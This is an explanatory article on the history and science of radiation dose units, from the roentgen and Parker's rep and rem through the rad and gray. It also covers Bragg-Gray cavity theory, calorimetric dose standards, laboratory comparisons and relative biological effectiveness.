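In 1956 the ICRU pointed out that "maximum permissible dose" could refer to roentgens, rads or rems. Treatment records were ambiguous even when they gave the unit, because a radiologist could record the exposure at the skin's position without the patient, at the skin with backscatter, or somewhere inside the body. In the ICRU's example, the first two differ by 36 percent. If one hospital prescribed 1,000 roentgens without backscatter and another copied the treatment but counted backscatter in the total, the second patient would receive about a quarter less radiation. The ICRU asked hospitals to say which exposure they meant and to record the absorbed dose in rads as well.

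### Why the ICRU kept the roentgen

The ICRU did not think these faults justified giving up the roentgen. Most treatments in 1956 still used X-rays and gamma rays of moderate energy, for which the ICRU had intended the unit, and it judged that for these the limitations "have not been serious". In soft tissue away from bone, f varied so little that the same number of roentgens from different X-ray machines delivered almost the same number of rads.

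Laboratories could also measure exposure in roentgens accurately. The ICRU estimated that the errors in a free-air chamber measurement would total no more than 1.1 percent, even if every error was at its maximum and in the same direction. Hospitals already had thimble chambers calibrated in roentgens, and the ICRU thought direct measurements of absorbed dose were unlikely to replace ionization measurements for several years.

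The ICRU recommended the roentgen for describing the output of a machine and as the first step in calculating absorbed dose. A hospital physicist could keep the same instruments, measure the exposure and look up f, the factor for converting exposure to absorbed dose, for the beam and the tissue. The ICRU warned that calculations based only on phantoms, the blocks or tanks that stand in for a body, could be grossly wrong for real patients because of air spaces and bone.

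## How did neutrons and plutonium lead to the rep and the rem?

The roentgen worked well enough for hospitals because they treated patients mainly with photons. Workers on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, encountered more kinds of radiation. Reactors gave off gamma rays and neutrons, used fuel gave off beta particles and gamma rays, and the plutonium extracted from the fuel gave off alpha particles. One person could receive all of these in a single shift, but the roentgen applied only to the gamma rays.

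As Eisenbud recounts in the memorial essay *Herbert M. Parker*, the world had extracted little more than a kilogram of radium before the war, which had already killed more than a hundred people, mainly through its use in luminous compounds. The Manhattan Project expected to process the radioactive equivalent of hundreds of tons of radium. Herbert Parker, the physicist who had built a free-air chamber in Seattle, joined the project's Chicago laboratory in 1942. He set up the safety program at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1943 and moved to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, a year later.

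### Why separate limits were not enough

Parker's colleague from Seattle, the radiologist Simeon Cantril, lectured project staff on safe doses in May 1943. *The Biologic Effects of Radiation* (Cantril, 1943) states that a normal person could receive 0.1 roentgen of gamma rays "day in and day out" without permanent damage. Cantril admitted that this "tolerance dose" had started as a mixture of opinion and rather scant observation, plus a safety factor. One roentgen a day would certainly injure people, so the safety margin was at most tenfold. A single dose of about 600 roentgens would kill within weeks or months, while a worker at the daily limit would take about 16 years to accumulate that much.

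Cantril set the limit for fast neutrons at 0.01 roentgen a day and expected to revise it. A neutron measurement in roentgens could only be a reading on some instrument.

Separate limits for gamma rays and neutrons could let a worker receive too much radiation in total. If a worker received 0.08 roentgen of gamma rays and had a neutron reading of 0.008 on the same day, each would be within its limit, but together they would use up 160 percent of the day's allowance. Safety staff needed a single number for each worker that they could add up over days and years. Later rules depended on such a number. In the United States, *Maximum Permissible Radiation Exposures to Man* (1958), from the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP), capped the whole-body total at 5 rems for each year of age beyond 18, so a 30-year-old worker could have accumulated at most 60 rems.

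The project's blood counts reflected the combined effect of all penetrating radiation. Radiation injures the tissues that make blood, and Cantril told staff that the count could change within an hour of a large whole-body overexposure. He kept anyone whose normal white-cell count was under 5,000 per cubic millimeter out of jobs with possible exposure. But a blood count shows an overexposure only after it has happened.

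### The n unit and the energy unit

Robert Stone, who headed the health division at Chicago, already had clinical experience with neutrons. Between 1938 and 1943, he and his colleagues at the University of California treated 250 cancer patients with neutrons from a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles. They measured the dose by placing a Victoreen chamber, a commercial thimble chamber that read up to 100 roentgens, in the neutron beam. They read its scale as if the beam were X-rays and called each unit an "n".

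Svensson and Landberg (1994) report in *Neutron Therapy* that Stone estimated one n to be about 2.5 rad in tissue. One roentgen of ordinary X-rays leaves about 0.95 rad in muscle, so the same chamber reading meant about 2.6 times as much absorbed energy when the beam was neutrons. The chamber contained too little hydrogen to stand in for tissue, so this ratio depended on the chamber's construction and the energy of the neutrons. A laboratory with a different chamber could measure a different number of n for the same beam.

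The British physicist L. H. Gray, after whom the gray is named, avoided this problem by defining his unit through energy. One "energy unit" of neutrons deposited as much energy in tissue as one roentgen of penetrating gamma rays deposits in water, about 93 ergs per gram. The unit did not depend on any particular chamber, but it also did not account for how much more harm neutrons do than gamma rays for the same energy.

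### Parker's two steps

ORAU's *Why Did They Call It That?* credits the physicist Leonidas Marinelli with the first roentgen equivalent for a radiation other than photons, in his case beta particles. Parker extended the idea to every kind of radiation in two steps.

His first unit was the rep, short for "roentgen equivalent physical". One rep was a dose of any ionizing radiation that left as much energy in tissue as one roentgen of X-rays or gamma rays was thought to leave. For gamma rays, staff could count one roentgen as one rep.

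Neutrons were harder to measure. A 1952 handbook from the NCRP describes a pair of chambers for measuring them. One contains a hydrogen-rich gas such as methane and has a paraffin lining thick enough to stop the fastest protons that the neutrons knock loose. Gamma rays ionize this gas too, so a second chamber of the same volume contains a gas of high atomic number, which responds to gamma rays but much less to neutrons. Wiring the two chambers in opposition subtracts the gamma-ray signal. To calibrate the pair, a physicist rewires them so that their signals add, then exposes them to a known amount of gamma radiation. The handbook calls the calibration of neutron detectors difficult and "not entirely satisfactory". It also lets surveyors report neutrons as the number that cross each square centimeter per second, which must still be converted to a dose.

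Parker's second unit weighted the first for harm:

dose in rem = dose in rep × factor for biological effect

Parker first named the biological unit the reb, for "roentgen equivalent biological". Then, probably in late 1943 or early 1944, he gave a talk at Oak Ridge with a heavy cold, and the audience could not tell "reb" from "rep", so he changed the name to rem, for "roentgen equivalent man" (or "mammal"). One rem of neutrons was supposed to do the same harm as one rem of gamma rays, so staff could add the two doses. ORAU quotes Parker as calling the scheme a "reduction to a single standard".

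Wartime secrecy slowed the rem's spread. Cantril and Parker (1947) wrote *The Tolerance Dose* as a project report in January 1945, but the public edition came out two years later. The rem first appeared in a scientific journal in 1950, in Parker's paper in *Radiology*.

### Was a rep 83 ergs or 93?

The rep was flawed because it was based on the roentgen, and one roentgen of exposure deposits different amounts of energy in different tissues. The rep's size also depended on the energy needed to produce an ion pair in air, which physicists had not yet settled.

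Parker's early figure was 83 ergs per gram. Physicists then commonly assumed 32.5 electronvolts per ion pair, which gives 83.8 ergs per gram of air for one roentgen. The ICRU later used 34 electronvolts.

Water is closer to body tissue than air is, and a gram of it has about 11 percent more electrons than a gram of air. The same roentgen of gamma rays therefore leaves about 83.8 × 1.11 = 93 ergs in a gram of water. The NCRP handbook adopted this figure, which is Gray's, in 1952 and says that its own was "deliberately changed" to agree with him. The increase from 83 to 93 comes entirely from replacing air with water and required no new measurement.

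New measurements then made both numbers out of date. With the ICRU's 34 electronvolts, the figure for water became about 97.

The change hardly mattered in practice for gamma rays, because staff went on measuring roentgens, but it did matter for beta particles and neutrons, whose doses they calculated from energy. A neutron dose of 83 ergs per gram was 1 rep under the old value and 0.89 rep under the new one. Any limit in reps now allowed 12 percent more energy per gram, and a reader of an old dose record had to know which value the writer had used. *Atomic Medicine*, a medical textbook, notes that the rep could stand for anything from about 80 to 100 ergs per gram.

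The 1952 handbook gave the energy absorbed per roentgen in tissue as 60 to 100 ergs per gram, but its calculations of permissible exposure ignored this variation. The low end of the range applies to fat exposed to soft X-rays, while bone can fall far outside it. The rad, which replaced the rep, did not depend on the roentgen.

### How much worse were neutrons?

Biologists had been comparing neutrons with X-rays since the mid-1930s. Raymond Zirkle, Paul Aebersold and others found that neutrons were 2 to 5 times as effective, based on the survival of wheat seedlings, fruit fly eggs, fern spores, mice and mouse tumors. In Britain in 1940, Gray and his colleagues found ratios of 1.5 to 5 in bacteria, plants and transplanted tumors, according to *Clinical Radiobiology of Fast Neutron Therapy*. In *Comparative Effects of Neutrons and X-rays on Three Tumors Irradiated in vitro*, Axelrod, Aebersold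 and Lawrence attributed the difference to neutrons concentrating their ionization in small volumes.

In Manhattan Project experiments on rabbits, Zirkle and Leon Jacobson found that neutrons were, unit for unit, 6 or 7 times as effective as 200-kilovolt X-rays at killing the animals or damaging their blood. Because the ratio varied among organisms, Cantril rounded it up to 10 for safety. His neutron limit of 0.01 a day was a tenth of the gamma-ray limit.

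The meaning of those ratios depends on the unit used for the doses. If the rabbit doses were chamber readings like Stone's n, each unit of neutrons carried about 2.6 times as much energy as a roentgen of X-rays. Per unit of energy, neutrons would then have been only about 2.5 times as harmful as X-rays, and Cantril's 10 would shrink to about 4. Anyone who multiplied a dose in reps by 10 would have counted the extra energy twice and erred on the safe side by overestimating the harm.

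Stone's results suggest that no single factor could be right for every injury. He considered a course of treatment complete only when the skin had reddened well, but the late damage was far worse than one would expect from similar reddening after X-rays. One man with cancer of the larynx received 500 n to each side of his neck in 19 treatments. Five years later his skin had become fixed to the larynx, and the whole area felt hard. Svensson and Landberg describe him as the only patient in Stone's second series whom another treatment might have cured. Stone concluded in 1948 that neutron therapy as his group had practiced it should stop.

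Plutonium posed a different problem because its alpha particles do their harm from inside the body, so a meter on a worker's clothing gives no useful measure of the danger. Plutonium that settles in bone irradiates living cells for years. The best evidence about this danger came from people who had radium in their bones. By 1958 the NCRP was setting limits for elements that settle in bone by comparing the energy they release there with the energy from 0.1 microgram of radium-226 and its decay products. It also adjusted for the material's location within the bone and its biological effectiveness. A gram of radium-226 undergoes about 16 times as many decays per second as a gram of plutonium-239, so a comparison of energy alone would let a worker carry many times more plutonium than radium by mass. The adjustment for location matters because the two elements settle in different parts of the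 bone.

### One day's mixed exposure

Suppose a worker's bone marrow receives 0.040 roentgen of gamma rays, 0.006 rep of fast neutrons and 0.001 rep of alpha particles from plutonium in the bone. Cantril's factor for neutrons was 10. Alpha particles ionize at least as densely as the protons that neutrons set loose, so we use 10 for them here too.

| Radiation | Dose to marrow (rep) | Factor | Dose to marrow (rem) |
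|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays | 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 |
| Fast neutrons | 0.006 | 10 | 0.060 |
| Alpha particles | 0.001 | 10 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.047 | | 0.110 |

The worker's dose for the day is less than half of a daily limit of 0.1 when measured in reps, but 10 percent over it when measured in rems. Neutrons supply about an eighth of the energy but more than half of the weighted dose.

If the worker also received 0.030 rep of beta particles from outside, the skin would stop nearly all of them, so the total for the marrow would stay the same. The skin would receive the gamma rays, neutrons and beta particles but not the alpha particles, for a total of 0.076 rep, or 0.130 rem. A total in rems therefore has to refer to a particular tissue.

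The result also depends heavily on the factor for neutrons. If the factor is 4 instead of 10, the dose to the marrow falls to 0.074 rem and the worker is within the limit, although the marrow has absorbed the same energy.

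## How did absorbed dose replace exposure, and how is it measured?

Every dose in rem was calculated from the energy that radiation deposited in tissue, but in the late 1940s there was no international unit for that energy. The rep depended on the roentgen and had several different values.

In July 1950 the ICRU met in London for the first time in 13 years. Up to 41 people had attended its prewar meetings, but by Taylor's account eight or ten did most of the work. The reorganized commission had 13 members. American and British committees had spent a year or two working out how to state doses as energy and had circulated their ideas in advance, so the members agreed fairly easily.

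They recommended that doses of ionizing radiation, when related to biological effects, be stated as the energy absorbed per gram of irradiated material, in ergs. According to the preface to the ICRU's half of the ICRP and ICRU's *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1951), the ICRU had built its unit around a measuring technique and had made an "embarrassing number of revisions" in 25 years as techniques changed. The ICRP had a different reason: it now had to set limits for beta particles and neutrons as well as X-rays, and it found the roentgen "not an acceptable unit of dose for all ionizing radiations". For beta particles on the skin, it set the weekly limit at the energy that 1.5 roentgens of penetrating gamma rays would leave in each gram.

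The ICRU kept the roentgen as the unit of "quantity or dose" for X-rays and gamma rays, so its recommendations now contained two kinds of dose. It gave the new kind no specially named unit because it considered a special name unacceptable for a mere multiple of the fundamental unit, the erg per gram.

### The rad

Three years later, in Copenhagen, the ICRU adopted such a name, absorbed dose, and gave the quantity a unit, the rad, equal to 100 ergs per gram. Taylor gives two reasons for the change. Physicists were using much higher energies than anyone had imagined in the 1930s, and the roentgen did not always suit those energies. A unit based on energy would also work for alpha particles, beta particles and neutrons.

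Defining the rad as 100 ergs per gram made the change from roentgens easier for doctors. One roentgen gives muscle nearly one rad, so a radiologist who knew how skin reacted to 1,000 roentgens could expect much the same from 1,000 rads. In ergs per gram, the same treatment would have been a dose of about 95,000. The ICRU wrote in 1962 that doctors could readily transfer their experience with the old unit to the new one in many situations, though not all.

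The name "rad" is probably not an acronym for "radiation absorbed dose", though many people believe it is. The ICRU never explained the name, and ORAU notes that it would probably have done so if the word were an acronym. Taylor, the commission's secretary in 1953, later wrote that somebody "simply suggested" it as a word. About three decades earlier, researchers had used the same name for a unit connected with mouse tumors.

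The Dutch and British members also brought proposals to Copenhagen for a better definition of the roentgen. The commission was unhappy with the existing wording and accepted that the proposals had merit, but it left the definition unchanged. The members thought that radiologists might feel somebody was changing their unit, and that this could outweigh any gain in precision. Some also thought that the rad would eventually make the roentgen less important.

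Hospitals could make little use of the rad until the 1956 conversion tables appeared. In the report containing them, the ICRU admitted that it had not properly explained the idea behind the new unit.

### From "exposure dose" to exposure

In 1956 the ICRU compromised with the ICRP on the name "exposure dose", which fitted badly with the ICRU's own policy. In its report that year, the ICRU warned that decisions based on expediency are usually unwise in the long run, but a few pages later said it had "considered [it] expedient" to retain the word "dose".

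The report also tried to reassure radiologists that they would measure and record roentgens as before, and that the new name only meant a reading in roentgens was "not the final answer" in every problem. A dose in rads was not the final answer either, because its biological effect depended on other factors, but the ICRU considered it the limit of physical measurement at the time.

In 1958 the ICRU set up a committee to review the whole system of quantities and units. It told the committee to put consistency and rigor ahead of history and allowed it to reject any existing quantity or unit. Over thirty years, the quantities that radiologists used had drifted away from those of physics and engineering. Reconciling them completely might have meant abandoning the medical quantities, which the ICRU was reluctant to do because it doubted that doctors would understand or use the replacements any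 better.

The ICRU approved the committee's definitions at Montreux, Switzerland, in April 1962, making the roentgen a unit of exposure only and the rad a unit of absorbed dose only. It also shortened "exposure dose" to "exposure" because it had long wanted to reserve "dose" for absorbed dose, although the same report introduced the dose equivalent, a weighted dose for radiation protection.

It also changed the symbol for the roentgen from r to R, "with considerable reluctance and some misgivings", because other scientific bodies had agreed to capitalize the symbols of units named after people. It expected the change to cause more annoyance than confusion.

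Kerma, the starting energy of the charged particles that photons or neutrons set free in each gram, also got its name in 1962. Neutron physicists already used a similar quantity, "first collision dose", and some stated it in rads. The ICRU objected to using rads because kerma and absorbed dose can differ. For example, a few centimeters inside a body in a cobalt-60 beam, absorbed dose is slightly higher than kerma because the electrons depositing energy there come from shallower tissue, where the beam is stronger.

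Kerma also played the role for neutrons that exposure played for photons, describing a beam by its effect on a small sample of a chosen material. For photons in air, exposure and kerma are nearly equivalent, except that exposure is expressed as charge and kerma as energy.

### The gray

By the 1970s most of science was moving to the International System of Units (SI), whose natural unit of absorbed dose is the joule per kilogram. Wyckoff, Allisy and Lidén (1975), in *The new special names of SI units*, report that the ICRU recommended special names for the new radiation units in 1974. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), which governs the SI, adopted the gray at its meeting of May and June 1975. Its resolution (CGPM, 1975) gives three reasons: the ICRU urgently wanted to extend the SI to radiology, the units should be as easy as possible for non-specialists, and errors in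 treatment carried grave risks.

One gray is 100 rad, so doses in gray were no longer numerically close to exposures in roentgens, as doses in rad had been. Many hospitals kept the old numbers by prescribing in centigrays, each equal to one rad.

The conference also allowed the gray for related quantities such as kerma, whereas the ICRU had reserved the rad for absorbed dose. A measurement in grays therefore needs the name of the quantity as well as the material.

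The ICRU named the gray after L. H. Gray, who had died in 1965. He had been its vice-chairman, but the commission cited his work on measurement, which gave physicists a way to find the absorbed dose in a solid from the ions produced in a small pocket of gas.

### The Bragg–Gray relation

Nobody can put a meter inside solid muscle and read off the energy absorbed in each gram. Gray's 1936 solution developed an idea of the physicist William Henry Bragg. Suppose photons pass through a block of graphite and set electrons moving in all directions. Inside the block is an air bubble so small that it hardly disturbs the electrons. They cross it as if it were graphite, and very few start or stop inside it.

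Let N be the number of electrons that cross each square centimeter. As an electron passes through a material it loses energy at a rate called the mass stopping power, S, which is the energy lost for each gram per square centimeter of material in its path. The energy that the electrons leave per gram is then

in the air: N × S(air)

in the graphite: N × S(graphite)

N is the same in both, so it cancels when the second line is divided by the first:

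energy per gram of graphite = energy per gram of air × S(graphite) ÷ S(air)

The energy per gram of air comes from counting ions. If the electrons make J ion pairs in each gram, and each pair costs them an average energy W, they leave J × W. Writing s for the ratio of the stopping powers gives

E = J × W × s

where E is the energy absorbed per gram of graphite. The ICRU printed this relation in 1950, in the same set of recommendations that introduced energy per gram, because it was the only practical way of measuring the quantity that the commission was recommending.

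A real beam contains electrons of many energies, so s must be averaged over them. It changes slowly with energy because electrons lose energy mostly by colliding with other electrons, and light materials have broadly similar numbers of electrons per gram.

Gray's relation contains no photon terms. It requires only that the same electrons cross the gas and the solid, whereas a measurement of exposure needs electronic equilibrium. It therefore works at energies well above the roentgen's limit of 3 MeV. It can also give the dose beside a bone or just under the skin, if the chamber is shallow and its walls are very thin. Beta particles and electron beams from accelerators pose no special difficulty because they are already charged particles.

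### A worked example

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), at Sèvres near Paris, keeps the reference standard against which national laboratories check their measurements of absorbed dose. For cobalt-60 gamma rays, the standard is a flat graphite chamber with a cavity 45 millimeters across and about 5 millimeters deep. Physicists place it in a tank of water, 5 centimeters below the surface and one meter from the source. *Key comparison BIPM.RI(I)-K4 of the absorbed dose to water standards* (Kessler, Minniti and Tosh, 2025) lists all the constants.

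The chamber holds 6.7942 cubic centimeters of air. At 0 °C and normal pressure, dry air has a density of 1.2930 milligrams per cubic centimeter, so the mass is 8.785 milligrams. Suppose that, after correction to those conditions, the chamber collects one billionth of a coulomb per second. Each second, the charge per kilogram of air is

J = 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 8.785 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.138 × 10⁻⁴ coulomb per kilogram

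An ion pair takes 33.97 electronvolts on average and contributes one electron's charge to the current. W is therefore also 33.97 joules per coulomb, and the dose to the air is

1.138 × 10⁻⁴ × 33.97 = 3.867 × 10⁻³ gray

The ratio s, combined with a small correction for the way the cavity disturbs the electrons, is 0.9958. The dose to the graphite is

3.867 × 10⁻³ × 0.9958 = 3.851 × 10⁻³ gray

Doctors need the dose to water because water is much closer to soft tissue than graphite is. Water has about 11 percent more electrons per gram than graphite, so it absorbs more energy from the same photons. With two smaller adjustments included, the conversion multiplies the graphite dose by 1.117, giving 4.301 milligrays.

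The remaining corrections are all under 1 percent. The beam is slightly weaker toward the edges of the cavity than at its center (0.56 percent), the air is humid instead of dry (0.30 percent), and a few ions recombine before they reach the electrodes (0.19 percent). Together with two smaller corrections, these raise the result to 4.316 milligrays.

The water receives about 4.3 milligrays per second, close to the actual dose rate in the BIPM's beam. At that rate, a dose of one gray takes a little under four minutes.

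### When the relation fails

The cavity must be small compared with the distance the electrons travel. Electrons from cobalt-60 gamma rays typically travel more than a meter in air, so a 5-millimeter gap is small by comparison. A 10 keV electron stops after about 2.4 millimeters and could not cross the gap. For low-energy X-rays, the ICRU therefore advised physicists in 1956 to use a chamber that a laboratory had calibrated against a free-air chamber.

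An oversized cavity can cause a large error, as with an air cavity in bone irradiated by 30 keV photons. If the cavity is small, its electrons come from the bone, and the doses to bone and air are nearly equal because s is close to 1. If it is many centimeters wide, most of its electrons come from the air inside it, and the bone dose is about five times the air dose. Applying s to the large cavity would underestimate the bone dose by a factor of about five.

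The derivation also assumes that an electron loses its energy smoothly and deposits it where it loses it. Some collisions knock out secondary electrons, called delta rays, that are fast enough to carry energy out of the bubble. The ICRU judged in 1956 that it could ignore them when the chamber walls were similar to air, since it knew the stopping powers only to about 1 percent. Delta rays matter more in walls of heavy metal.

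Neutron dose is hard to measure because the protons that neutrons knock loose have short ranges. Physicists can fill the chamber with a gas of the same atomic composition as its walls. The stopping powers of the gas and walls are then nearly equal, so s is about 1 and the size of the cavity hardly matters.

Any error in W or s also passes directly into the dose. In 1956, the uncertainty from W alone was about 3 percent.

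### Measuring the heat

Absorbed dose is the energy absorbed per kilogram, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. Calorimetry finds the dose from the resulting rise in temperature, without counting ions or knowing W.

The drawback is the size of the rise. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,181 joules, so one gray warms it by

1 ÷ 4,181 = 0.00024 °C

or about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Measuring that rise to 0.15 percent means detecting a change of less than half a millionth of a degree. In 1950 the ICRU described calorimetric methods as "not usually practicable".

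The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the National Bureau of Standards is now called, bases its absorbed dose on a water calorimeter that Steve Domen designed. Very pure water sits in a sealed glass vessel inside a larger volume of water. Thermistors, which are small resistors whose resistance changes steeply with temperature, record the warming while the beam is on. Heat spreads slowly through still water, so the temperature at one point stays close to the value set by the dose there. The physicists multiply the rise by the heat capacity of water and apply corrections:

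D = ΔT × c × corrections

The ICRU noted in its 1962 report that heat and absorbed energy are not always equal. Some of the energy may go into chemical bonds instead, and the heat may spread before anyone measures it. Radiation breaks up water molecules, and the fragments react with each other and with any impurities. These reactions can absorb or release heat, and physicists call the resulting difference between absorbed energy and heat the heat defect. NIST takes it to be zero in its sealed water, with an uncertainty of 0.30 percent. That is the largest single uncertainty in the calorimeter measurement, twice the uncertainty in the temperature rise.

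A calorimeter can also use graphite, where the chemistry is much less of a problem. One gray warms graphite by about 1.4 thousandths of a degree, six times as much as it warms water. But this gives the dose to graphite, which physicists then have to convert to a dose to water.

NIST made its calorimeter measurements between 1991 and 1999. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years, and the source is now too weak for the calorimeter. NIST instead finds the dose rate with seven ionization chambers that it calibrated in the same beam.

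### How accurately do laboratories know the gray?

In October 2023 the BIPM and NIST compared their standards for absorbed dose to water. NIST calibrated two of its thimble chambers before and after the BIPM calibrated them in Sèvres. A calibration gives the dose to water per unit of charge the chamber collects. For one chamber, NIST found 54.00 grays per microcoulomb and the BIPM found 53.92. A hospital using such a chamber would calculate a dose of 1.08 grays from either figure for a reading of 0.02 microcoulomb.

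Averaged over the two chambers, the NIST value was 1.0019 times the BIPM value. The difference was about a third of the ratio's standard uncertainty, 0.57 percent. The true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the measured value about two times in three. The BIPM estimates the uncertainty of its dose rate at 0.19 percent, and NIST estimates its own at 0.47 percent.

This agreement is stronger evidence than a match between two chambers of the same design, because one laboratory counted ions and the other measured heat. The two methods are not completely independent, since physicists settled the value of W partly by comparing ionization chambers with graphite calorimeters. The product W × s has a smaller uncertainty than W alone because a chamber and a calorimeter in the same graphite give the product directly. Kessler and colleagues put the product's uncertainty at 0.08 percent, while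 Kessler and Burns (2024), in *Measuring conditions and uncertainties for the comparison and calibration*, give 0.35 percent for W by itself.

Kessler and colleagues also list the results of 27 laboratories in the same series of cobalt-60 comparisons. The largest difference from the BIPM value is 0.48 percent, and every laboratory agrees with the BIPM value within its stated uncertainty at the 95 percent level. In July 2026, Kessler, Sander and colleagues reported in *Measurement of absorbed dose to water for Cobalt 60* a ratio of 0.9998 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with an uncertainty of 0.67 percent.

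Most radiotherapy now uses accelerators instead of cobalt-60, but the BIPM has no accelerator of its own. Its staff used to take a graphite calorimeter to national laboratories for three weeks at a time, and risked damaging or losing it on the way. According to a talk at CIRMS (2023), an American council on radiation measurement, the BIPM has had a contract since 2017 to use a nearby accelerator instead of travelling. The talk gives the calorimeter's uncertainty as 0.34 percent for beams of 6 to 20 million volts. *Measurement of absorbed dose to water for high-energy photon beams* (Kessler, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and BIPM standards for accelerator beams agreed within the standard uncertainty of 0.77 percent.

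National laboratories pass these values on by calibrating hospitals' chambers. If a country has no primary standard, the BIPM calibrates its national reference chamber. These uncertainties apply to a simple beam in a tank of water. Hospitals add their own errors when they calculate the dose to a tumor surrounded by lung and bone.

For X-rays of 10 to 50 kilovolts, the BIPM still uses free-air chambers, the type of instrument the 1928 roentgen was based on. It now states the result as air kerma, in grays, with an uncertainty of 0.39 percent. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from W, the factor that converts the measured charge to energy.

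## How is absorbed dose weighted for biological effect?

The harm that a gray does depends on the type of radiation. Biologists measure this difference by relative biological effectiveness (RBE), the ratio of the doses of two radiations that have the same effect. If 1 gray of gamma rays and 0.1 gray of neutrons each kill half the cells in a dish, the neutrons have an RBE of 10 for that effect in those cells. The term seems to date from 1931, when Gioacchino Failla and Paul Henshaw compared X-rays with gamma rays. ICRP's *Relative Biological Effectiveness (RBE), Quality Factor (Q), and Radiation Weighting Factor (wR)* (2003), which reviews several decades of such experiments, reports that Failla and Henshaw already noticed that the result depended on what they irradiated.

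### Neutrons and tumors in rats

In one of the largest experiments, researchers at the French atomic energy commission gave male rats a single dose of either gamma rays or fission neutrons, the kind released when uranium splits. The gamma-ray doses ranged from 1 to 7 grays, while the neutron doses went as low as 12 milligrays. They judged which solid tumors had contributed significantly to each rat's death and compared the rates of these lethal tumors between groups.

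One gray of gamma rays raised the rate to 2.9 times the rate in unexposed rats, an excess of 1.9 with a standard error of 0.4. Twenty milligrays of neutrons produced the same excess, with a standard error of 0.6. The RBE was therefore 1,000 ÷ 20, or 50. Twelve milligrays of neutrons gave an excess of 1.0, about as expected if the effect of neutrons is proportional to dose.

The RBE of 50 is rough. If the effect is proportional to dose, the neutron group's standard error alone gives a range of about 35 to 65. For life shortening in the same rats, the RBE was only 30 to 35. The experiment also included no gamma-ray doses below 1 gray, so it could not show whether the RBE would be higher at the much lower doses that workers receive.

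### Why RBE rises as the dose falls

There is good reason to expect a higher RBE at low doses. The clearest evidence comes from dicentrics, abnormal chromosomes that form when two broken chromosomes join up wrongly. A dicentric needs two breaks close together. A proton that a neutron has knocked loose often makes both, so the number of dicentrics is proportional to the neutron dose. The track of a single fast electron seldom does, but two electrons can make one break each, and the chance of that rises with the square of the dose:

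neutrons: effect = a × D

gamma rays: effect = α × D + β × D²

Setting the two effects equal gives the RBE at a gamma-ray dose D:

RBE = M ÷ (1 + D/c)

Here M is a ÷ α, the maximum RBE, approached at very small doses. The crossover dose c is α ÷ β, the gamma-ray dose at which one-track and two-track damage are equal. For dicentrics in human white blood cells and neutrons of about 0.4 MeV, M is about 80 and c is about 0.2 gray. The RBE is then about 13 at a gamma-ray dose of 1 gray, 53 at 0.1 gray and 76 at 0.01 gray. It rises as the dose falls because gamma rays do less damage per gray at smaller doses, while neutrons do the same damage per gray throughout this range.

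Experiments rarely reach doses low enough to observe the maximum RBE. One exception was an experiment on the spiderwort plant, *Tradescantia*, in which a mutation turns cells in the flower's hairs pink. The mutations are so easy to count that researchers could detect the effect of less than a milligray of neutrons. The RBE, measured against X-rays, leveled off at 50 to 60.

Giving gamma rays slowly also raises the RBE of neutrons, because cells have time to repair one break before another electron makes a second. Argonne National Laboratory compared neutrons averaging 0.85 MeV with cobalt-60 gamma rays by how much each shortened the lives of mice. Life shortening is a useful measure because at low dose rates it comes almost entirely from extra cancers, and researchers don't have to decide which tumor killed each mouse. The table gives the maximum RBE for each schedule, with its standard error.

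| Schedule | Female mice | Male mice |
|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 12 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 |
| One exposure a week for 60 weeks | 43 ± 6 | 24 ± 4 |
| 22 hours a day, 5 days a week, for 59 weeks | not given | 42 ± 7 |

In principle, each schedule should give the same maximum, because the formula already accounts for dose. In practice, the small one-track part of the gamma-ray effect is hard to estimate using data from mice that received large single doses.

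Britain's radiation protection board tried to avoid the difficulty by using the gamma-ray results at high doses and assuming that gamma rays were half as effective at low doses. It estimated an RBE of 19 for females and 16 for males from the Argonne data. This method gives statistically more stable estimates, but they depend on the assumed factor of two, and the Argonne group estimated that factor at four for the slowest schedule.

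### One radiation, many RBEs

In 1956 the ICRU wrote that the RBE of two radiations "cannot in general be expressed by a single factor". It listed factors that affect RBE, including the type and degree of damage, the dose, the dose rate, the oxygen supply, the acidity and the temperature. Later experiments have confirmed this.

For tumors in mice, the maximum RBE of fission neutrons ranges from about 3 to 59, depending on the tissue. In one strain it was 19 (standard error 6) for lung tumors and 33 (standard error 12) for breast tumors. For myeloid leukemia, the RBE was 2.8 in one experiment with gamma rays at a high dose rate and 16 in another at a low dose rate.

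The effectiveness of alpha particles varies as much. In beagles with radioactive material in their bones, alpha particles were only about 3 times as effective as beta particles at doses that gave the most dogs bone cancer. At doses that gave cancer to just 8 percent of the dogs, 1.1 grays of alpha particles had the same effect as 27 grays of beta particles, an RBE of about 25.

There is human evidence for alpha particles too, partly from patients injected with Thorotrast, a thorium compound that made blood vessels visible on X-ray images. Their liver cancers suggest an RBE of about 20, but for leukemia the International Agency for Research on Cancer put the value at only 1 to 2. The two values are hard to compare, partly because alpha particles travel only a few cells' width and nobody knows exactly where the cells that give rise to leukemia lie in relation to the source.

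RBE also depends on the reference radiation. At low doses, 250-kilovolt X-rays cause about three times as many dicentrics per gray as cobalt-60 gamma rays. An experiment that finds an RBE of 8 for alpha particles against X-rays would therefore find about 24 against gamma rays. It is less clear whether X-rays are also more likely than gamma rays to cause cancer in people, because studies of patients and atomic bomb survivors differ in too many other ways to show it.

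RBE depends strongly on linear energy transfer (LET), the energy a particle deposits per micrometer of its track, but does not always rise with it. In 1995 Martin and colleagues fired helium nuclei at hamster embryo cells and measured cell death and transformation, in which a surviving cell starts to grow in the disorderly way cancer cells do. The RBEs are for low doses, relative to 250-kilovolt X-rays.

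| LET (keV per micrometer) | RBE for transforming cells | RBE for killing cells |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 9 |
| 100 | 37 | 10 |
| 120 | 10 | 12 |
| 150 | 7 | 10 |
| 180 | 3 | 8 |
| 200 | 6 | 7 |

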